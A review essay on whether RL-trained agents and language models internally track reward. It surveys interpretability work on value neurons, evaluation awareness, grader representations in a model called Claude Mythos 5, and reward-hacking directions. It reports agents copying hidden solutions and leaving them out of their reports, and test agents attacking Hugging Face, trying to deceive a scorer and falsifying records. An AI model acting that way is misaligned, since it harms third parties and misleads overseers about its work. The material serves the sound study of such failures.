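Other researchers have looked for estimates of reward that nobody planted. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent estimated. If the agent estimated a return of 2, then received no reward and moved to a situation it valued at 6, the error with a discount factor γ of 0.9 is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4.

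The researchers gave the language model Llama 3 70B a text-based game. In each round it chose left or right, then chose again, and only then received a reward, which depended on both choices. The prompt listed the results of earlier rounds and included an instruction to maximize reward. The model's weights never changed, so it could learn the game only from the prompt. It often found the best choices, and a Q-learning algorithm predicted its behaviour better than a rule that repeated earlier choices.

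A sparse autoencoder feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks correlated at 0.58 with the error that the Q-learning algorithm computed. Setting this feature to zero made the model earn significantly less and behave less like a Q-learning agent. Setting the feature least correlated with the error to zero did not make the model's choices less like a Q-learning agent's.

Llama therefore used something like a reward estimate, but the prompt had told it to seek reward. The rewards were also numbers in the prompt, unrelated to how its developers had trained it. In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of another agent in a five-by-five grid. Demircan and colleagues again found features that followed the error, and switching off four of them made the predictions worse. These features helped Llama model an agent that was learning from reward, though Llama was not seeking any itself.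 A model can therefore use such features whether or not it pursues reward.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model would reach a correct answer from there. They trained a small network to predict this value from one layer's activations, then discarded the inputs it relied on least. Fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons, which the researchers call "value neurons", were enough to preserve the prediction.

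To test whether the model needed these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer and measured accuracy on a set of math problems. The unedited model solved 75.2%. The table compares this edit with zeroing the same number of neurons, chosen either at random or by Wanda, a method for finding a network's most important parts.

| Layer edited | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons chosen by Wanda zeroed |
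|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The damage is surprisingly large if the neurons only forecast success. A student who could no longer tell whether she was about to succeed would probably still solve some problems, so the neurons may have other functions as well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they selected overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and they call the causal evidence preliminary. Editing layer 2 hardly changed accuracy on factual recall questions, which suggests that the edit did not disable the whole model. But recall questions need only short answers, so a damaged model has fewer chances to make mistakes.

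Value neurons predict success with modest accuracy. AUC measures the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the models had written anything, the neurons' predictions had an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for one model it predicted success on mathematics problems better than the neurons did.

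The same researchers found "dopamine neurons", which follow the change in value from one paragraph to the next. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a key step, for example, the change is 0.5. The researchers had models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest score from these neurons. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose the paragraph at random.

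In that experiment, the researchers' program made the choice. The gain suggests that the models had information about which paragraph was better but did not fully act on it. Luo and colleagues found something similar in language-model agents. A more direct test of reward-seeking would be to raise the predicted value of one line of reasoning and see whether the model follows it.

Reinforcement learning may not have created the value neurons. Two models trained separately from the same base model had many value neurons in the same positions, as one would expect if the base model already had them. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is also useful to a model trying only to solve the problem. These results show that language models can estimate reward, which the reward account requires, but the results are just as compatible with the proxy account.

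### An agent that knows where it should go

Arghal and colleagues looked for a representation of a destination, rather than a forecast of success, in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the model text grids showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and it moved one square at a time. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations.

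A probe with a hidden layer identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1% on grids of the same size. The model may store the map in a complicated form, or the stronger probe may compute part of the map itself. On the largest grids, 15 squares across, the decoded map misplaced the agent and the goal by fewer than two squares on average but showed the walls poorly.

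On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available on this blurred decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Chance explains some of this match, because on an open grid two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to a goal.

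The agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, averaging about 87% across the five grid sizes. The researchers attribute this to forcing a blurred map to give a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

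Probes could also read short plans from the model's activations. After the model had finished reasoning, a probe predicted its first move with 66.5% accuracy. A probe using activations recorded before the reasoning predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Researchers could read far more from the Sokoban agent. The language model can work out its route in writing, so it may have less need to store one beforehand.

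Editing the map had little effect. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choice of move only when they edited every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the move, which comes close to giving the model a different grid. Editing a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not change the move. The maze agent, by contrast, often changed course after an edit to one activation. The decoded goal location may still be a goal representation, but these edits did not establish that it is.

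The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how a model represents an assigned target, not what reinforcement learning made it pursue. However, the agent sometimes picked up a key when the instructions did not call for it. It did so in 17% of runs when the grid contained a key but no door, and in 67.3% when two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it.

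Arghal and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The key-collecting game agent had a similar habit, but learned it from reward. If the conjecture is right, a language model can be drawn to something that was associated with success in its training text, even if its own reward never depended on it.

### Representations of tests

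Several studies have examined whether models represent that they are being tested, which is close to representing a grader. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models distinguish tests from real use without being explicitly trained to. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for the same distinction in 35 openly available models. The best probe, from a Llama model with one billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.86. The distinction evidently does not require a capable model, and the probes may be detecting little more than prompt style.

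This information is found at different depths in different models. In the 35 models, the most accurate probe was typically a little before the midpoint of the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as real work, and found the strongest signal in the middle to late layers of five models. In a sixth, a probe on the last word of the prompt worked only in the first few layers.

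Reading the information was again easier than using it to change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that edits affected what the models did only when they were strong and spread over several layers. Still, a model that behaves differently in a test may be pursuing a good score, or it may have learned to be cautious in unusual scenarios.

### Graders inside Claude Mythos 5

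Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 contains more direct evidence about graders. The company examined training tasks in which the model wrote code and received reward partly for how it behaved. It analyzed a different version of the model from the one it released, and the differences could change the results.

The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns a set of activations into a short text description. Anthropic applied it at 50 random points in each piece of work and had another model check the descriptions for signs of a grader. In most of these cases, the model being studied seemed only to register that a grader existed, which Anthropic calls nominal awareness. In others, which it calls exploitative, the descriptions suggested that the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

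In one example, a coding agent found the finished solution in the history of the files it was working on, where nothing forbade it to look. It copied from the solution, presented its choice as ordinary engineering, and did not mention the source in its final report. As the agent justified this choice, the interpretability tool's output described reasoning that the justification had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader.

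The tool's descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers checked them by comparing the activations with vectors made from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair were about an assistant writing code, but only one said that someone would grade the code. Activations from work that the tool had flagged matched these vectors more closely. A search with sparse autoencoders found no clear feature for graders, so other methods might have missed the concept.

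Exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively in tasks that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for "grader hacking", in which a model could earn reward by exploiting another model that graded it. In those tasks, both kinds of awareness increased during training, and nominal awareness increased more. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model represent its graders more often in tasks where doing so could increase its reward.

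To test whether the grader vectors affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them in every layer, weakly enough to leave the quality of the writing almost intact. They counted how often the model showed three habits that they thought graders had encouraged: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. Suppression made all three less frequent. The model's reward for behaviour also fell, most when they suppressed the vector that most specifically described exploiting a judge.

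This is the best internal evidence for the reward account in a model that nobody deliberately trained to please its graders. A representation of the grader made the model do things that the grader rewarded, but it mostly affected presentation. Anthropic saw little influence on the overall content of the solutions or the model's approach to them, although it did not measure this. We might have expected a larger change if the model wrote good code only for the grader's approval.

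The grader could also be a cue rather than a goal. Training may have taught the model to announce its good conduct whenever a task looks graded, in which case removing the cue would remove the habit. Another of the company's experiments supports this reading. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, although awareness of graders fell only modestly. So other features of the prompts must also encourage the habits.

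A model that pursues approval should stop making such announcements as soon as it learns that its grader dislikes them, while a model with a habit should continue until training changes it. Anthropic proposes a different experiment, in which researchers would strengthen the grader representation and check whether the model cheats more. That would show whether the representation encourages misconduct, but it would not distinguish the two readings, because the representation could have the same effect if it were only a cue.

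Other researchers have looked for a representation of cheating itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) derived one vector from passages in which a model moves towards exploiting its reward and another from passages in which it declines to. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They overlap because both kinds of passage contain a decision about whether to cheat. A detector based on the first vector alone could therefore respond to a model that is about to refuse to cheat.

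*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes subtracting such a direction while an agent works, to test whether it causes cheating and not as a complete remedy. The test measures how often the agent chooses an easier grader or falsely claims to have finished. It also measures how often the agent succeeds, because an edit that reduced both cheating and success might only have damaged the agent.

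### What models leave out of their stated reasoning

Almost none of the grader awareness in Mythos 5 appeared in the text it wrote. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the internal tools did. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar training episode in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which considered internally how to hide its actions from a grader but wrote nothing about it in its scratchpad.

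Stated reasoning is also becoming harder to follow. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A model may take its grader into account without ever mentioning it, or may mention it only to describe its situation.

### Behaviour that internal studies have to explain

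In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, which the coding tasks had not rewarded. Neither a set of narrow tricks nor a simple desire for reward would explain this behaviour, so training must have changed something broader.

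In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers.

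Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had not turned on any such check. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to hack, and some falsified parts of their own records.

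The agents invented new methods, divided up the work and kept returning to the problem of the scorer, which is hard to reconcile with the no-goal account. The reward account explains why they cared about the scorer. Their mistake about the check also supports that account, because they acted on what they expected the scorer to reward rather than what it did reward.

Other behaviour is harder to explain if the agents wanted only their own reward. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but could provide information to other agents, which would not have increased their own reward. Many of them expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but that does not explain why they helped. METR reports a general inclination to help other agents, which looks more like a separate motive. The agents also showed no interest in altering their written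 reasoning, although a scorer with access to the full record could have read it. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about this.

All of this evidence comes from what the agents did and wrote. Suppressing their representation of the scorer, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, could help separate their motives. If the agents wanted a passing score, the suppression should make them lose interest in how the scorer worked, while an inclination to help other agents might persist. METR's investigators could not try this because they could not run the main model involved.

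## Whether these methods would detect an agent that pursued reward

Researchers have not found a game agent that learned, through ordinary reinforcement learning, to choose its actions by expected reward. This counts against the view that agents pursue reward only if their methods would have detected such an agent.

### Concepts chosen in advance

Researchers usually search for concepts they have already named, and cheese and box moves are easier to name than expected reward. *High-level interpretability*, a post on detecting the objectives of maze agents, describes one such search. Its method trains probes to read the positions of candidate objects, then takes the object that the agent's later layers encode best as the agent's goal. The method identified cheese as the target of a cheese-seeking network. It could not detect the goal of going to the top right, because probes could read that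 location in every network tested. It also cannot distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to encode the cheese's position.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the whole approach because it assumes goals can be listed and specified. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and every added condition creates another candidate goal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But researchers don't need a complete list to compare two candidate goals that predict different behaviour.

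Expected reward is also easier to detect than this objection suggests. The value head provides a label for it, which researchers have used to train probes on Sokoban and Pong agents. Taufeeque and colleagues also searched beyond named concepts by inspecting every channel of the Sokoban network, although the channels they could not interpret may still represent a concept they did not name.

### Information the network does not use

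A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *High-level interpretability* found that probes located the cheese better than their baseline even in a network with random weights, whose layers still pass on parts of the image. A reader pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image does. A probe therefore measures how accessible the information is.

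An untrained network is a useful comparison for this reason. The cheese-seeking network's middle and later layers scored higher for the cheese than the untrained network's, but the two networks scored about the same for a red gem that the agent had no reason to seek. Training had evidently made the cheese's position easier to read from the network, but this doesn't show that the agent acts on it.

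Interventions can show whether an agent uses a representation, but a failed intervention is hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues compared several ways of making the Sokoban agent take a different action. Editing through a probe for the agent's future moves worked in 20.7% of cases, editing the agent-movement channels directly worked in 53.2%, and editing the channels that hold the next action at the agent's square worked in 98.9%. Had they tried only the probe, they might have concluded that the network hardly used its plan. Similarly, if steering along a probe's direction for expected reward has little effect, the probe may have found the wrong direction.

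### Edits that take the network somewhere unnatural

Successful edits can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. This can happen even when every edited number is normal by itself. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and one input produces (1, 0) while another produces (0, 1). Combining the first number from the first input with the second number from the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Resampling the eleven cheese-tracking channels creates a similar mixture, because the other 117 channels still come from the original maze.

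The mixture is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, because the researcher may then see the expected behaviour and attribute it to the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can recognise such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and made about 1.4 million edits. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which edits had succeeded only through them. On a task about choosing pronouns, two common measures of how far an edit pushes activations from normal had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading edits tended to be closer to normal than the sound ones.

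A better check forces later neurons back into the range they occupy when the model normally gives the same answer. It then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

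Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the researchers optimised the edits but prevented them from using the direction that carried the information. The risk seems greatest when an algorithm searches for any edit that produces the desired output. Optimising a steering vector until a maze agent appears to seek reward could easily create that behaviour rather than reveal a goal the agent already had.

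The objection applies to the edit of the maze agent's channel 55, which used a value far above the channel's usual peak. However, editing all eleven channels with more ordinary values worked slightly better. The agent also had to find its way through several turns to reach an empty square. An unnatural signal might have started it toward the square, but it probably needed its usual route-finding to get there.

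### How many networks

Most of the internal evidence comes from single networks. The Sokoban findings are the best replicated, since they held in networks trained from other random starting points. For the maze, the behavioural regression and the cheese vector mostly held in related networks, but the eleven channels and the Heist results each come from a single network.

Replication is especially important for showing that something is absent. Suppose training produced a reward-pursuing agent from one in 20 random starting points. Five networks would then include no such agent 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Researchers would need to examine 59 networks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even with a method that never missed.

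### When the cheese and the reward always coincide

Studying more networks would not show whether they pursued the cheese or the reward if the two were in the same place in everything the researchers showed them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, has this problem more generally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function that gives every action the same reward makes any behaviour optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. And an agent's behaviour in one environment may be optimal under two quite different reward functions.

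A short corridor illustrates the third reason. The agent starts at square A and passes through B to reach the cheese, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the first reward function, reaching the cheese gives 10 and every other move gives 0. Under the second, moving from A to B gives 4.5, moving from B to the cheese gives 5, and moving from B back to A gives −5.

| Behaviour | Return under the first function | Return under the second function |
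|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the cheese | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Walk to B and back to A | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |

No behaviour in the corridor could reveal whether the agent cares about B for its own sake. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. It shows that even perfect knowledge of the best policy is not enough to determine the reward, but that the policy and the value function together are.

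Observing the best policy under two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can also determine the reward up to a constant. With a discount factor of 0.5, walking to B and back would still be worth nothing under the first function but would be worth 2 under the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows when two or more experts in different environments provide enough information.

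These results assume that each agent behaves optimally for its environment, whereas the maze agent keeps the same weights in every maze and often behaves poorly. They also recover a function from situations to numbers, which doesn't show what the numbers represent. "10 at the cheese" and "10 where the training program records reward" are the same function if the two squares are always the same. Features inside the network are ambiguous in the same way, so only inputs that put the cheese and the recorded reward on different squares can help distinguish the two.

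The agent's beliefs about its environment are another unknown. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers can also recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy of an agent that competently pursues many assigned goals. The paper's algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and infers from its choice which outcome it is more likely to achieve.

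This theorem does not cover the maze agent, which accepts no assigned goals, but the triangle explains why the agent's behaviour is ambiguous. Researchers know its policy and the real maze, but not what information the network has about the maze. An agent that pursues cheese but has wrong information about the cheese's location can take the same route as one that has accurate information and pursues an empty square. The dispute over whether channel 55 holds a belief or a motivation is an example of this ambiguity. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* likewise observes that researchers can redirect an agent with a fixed objective by editing its information about the world.

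### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure what a method would miss by applying it to agents whose goals they already know, as in the blind audit of a language model with a hidden objective. But success with a planted goal may not carry over to goals that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations. An automated investigator with access to those signs identified the purpose of the training much better than one without that access.

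No comparable blind test on a game agent appears to have been published. *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* argues that an agent must hold information about its target, which an overseer could read before the agent reaches it. *High-level interpretability* comes closest to testing this idea. The team recorded a network's activations after one move in each of 1,500 mazes containing cheese and a red gem. If probes read the gem's position better than the cheese's, the team would predict that the agent was heading for the gem. The probes read the cheese's position better, and the agent did pursue the cheese. But the team knew which network it was testing and offered the exercise as an illustration. The method also works only if each candidate goal has its own position, and the reward in an ordinary maze does not have one.

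Recording predictions beforehand guards against reading any result as support for a favourite theory. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers for probabilities in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* before the maze team published its findings. The options included a single objective, several goals active in different contexts, and "something else weirder". One reader gave 0.5% to a single objective and 99% to "something else weirder". Another gave a 75% chance that hand edits could not send the agent to a range of destinations in most mazes, which fits the uneven results the team later reported.

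Some of the questions were about what the team would conclude, so they tested the team's judgement more than the network. A better question was how often the agent's most probable move leads to the neighbouring square with the highest value estimate. Researchers could answer it by placing the agent on each neighbouring square and reading the value head's output. Frequent disagreement would be evidence against the claim that the agent pursues reward, but agreement would not show that the policy uses the value estimate.

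### An experiment to separate the three accounts

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes training an agent that sees its previous reward as part of each observation, then altering the displayed reward in tests. If the agent had learned to read its goal from the display, it would pursue the new reward, whereas if it had learned the goal directly, it would keep pursuing the old reward or do poorly on both. However, the agent could also come to pursue the display itself as a proxy.

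A maze can avoid this if no single object shows where the reward is. Suppose every maze contains cheese and a gem in random places, a lamp lights one of them, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. Only the lit object gives a reward of 10 in mazes with grey walls, and only the unlit object does in mazes with blue walls. The cheese has the reward in 90% of training mazes, and both wall colours are equally common whichever object is rewarded. Leaving aside discounting, an agent that always went to the cheese would average 9, one that always went to the lit object would average 5, and one that used both the lamp and the wall colour to find the reward would average 10.

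The researchers would first look for features that encode the cheese's square and the rewarded square, using mazes where the cheese gives reward half of the time. A linear probe cannot decode the rewarded square from separate signals for lamp and wall colour, because the lamp predicts reward in grey mazes and no reward in blue ones. If a probe succeeded on the trained network but failed on an untrained one, the network would have learned to combine the two signals during training.

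Resampling could then change one feature at a time. Repainting the walls moves the paying square to the other object and leaves the cheese where it was. Swapping the cheese and the gem under a fixed lamp moves the cheese and leaves the paying square where it was. The researchers would take only the relevant features from each altered maze and insert them while the network processed the original. The three accounts predict different results:

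| Account | Unedited maze where the gem pays | Paying-square features taken from the repainted maze | Cheese features taken from the swapped maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues reward | It goes to the gem | It switches to the other object | Its route does not change |
| The agent pursues a proxy, here the cheese | It goes to the cheese | Its route does not change | It goes to the square where the swapped maze has its cheese |
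| The agent has no goal | It makes its usual moves in familiar layouts and stalls or drifts in others | Single moves may change, without a coherent new route | Single moves may change, without a coherent new route |

An agent with several proxies would sometimes choose the gem in the unedited maze, depending on distance, but repainting the walls would not affect its choice. If each edit redirected the agent in some mazes, the network would be using both the cheese and an estimate of where reward is.

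The repainted maze also differs in wall colour, so the experiment needs a control. A maze with both the walls repainted and the lamp moved has the same rewarded square as the original, so features taken from it should have no effect. The researchers should also insert the features after the network has computed which square is rewarded. Otherwise, moving the cheese signal might also move the reward estimate.

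To find out whether the method works, they would train two kinds of reference agent. For the first, the cheese would always give reward, whatever the lamp and walls showed. For the second, the cheese and the gem would give reward equally often, so going to the cheese would yield an average reward of only 5. Tests in new mazes would confirm that the first kind pursued the cheese and the second pursued whichever object gave reward. Analysts would then receive the reference agents and the main agents without labels, and write down what they expected each edit to do. If they couldn't tell the two kinds of reference agent apart, a failure to find reward-seeking in the main agents would be only weak evidence that it was absent.

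The researchers could also vary how often the cheese gives no reward. Raising the rate from 0% to 1% and then 10% would show how often cheese and reward must diverge before networks start to track reward, as they eventually should if the argument for reward-seeking is right.

A feature that tracks the rewarded square across every combination of lamp state and wall colour would function as an estimate of expected reward. A sceptic could still call the rule "lit in grey mazes, unlit in blue ones" a complicated proxy, but an agent that never receives its reward as an input can learn nothing more direct.

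OpenAI researchers have run a behavioural experiment of this kind on language models. They used fine-tuning to change what a model believed its grader and other authorities preferred, then measured whose preference it followed. The model increasingly sided with the grader over the course of reinforcement learning, while the differences between other authorities stayed small. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that detecting such failures always requires working out how a model would have behaved in other circumstances, and lists interpretability as one of two ways to do so. Researchers could therefore edit the model's internal representation of the grader's preference and check whether its behaviour changes as it did after the fine-tuning.
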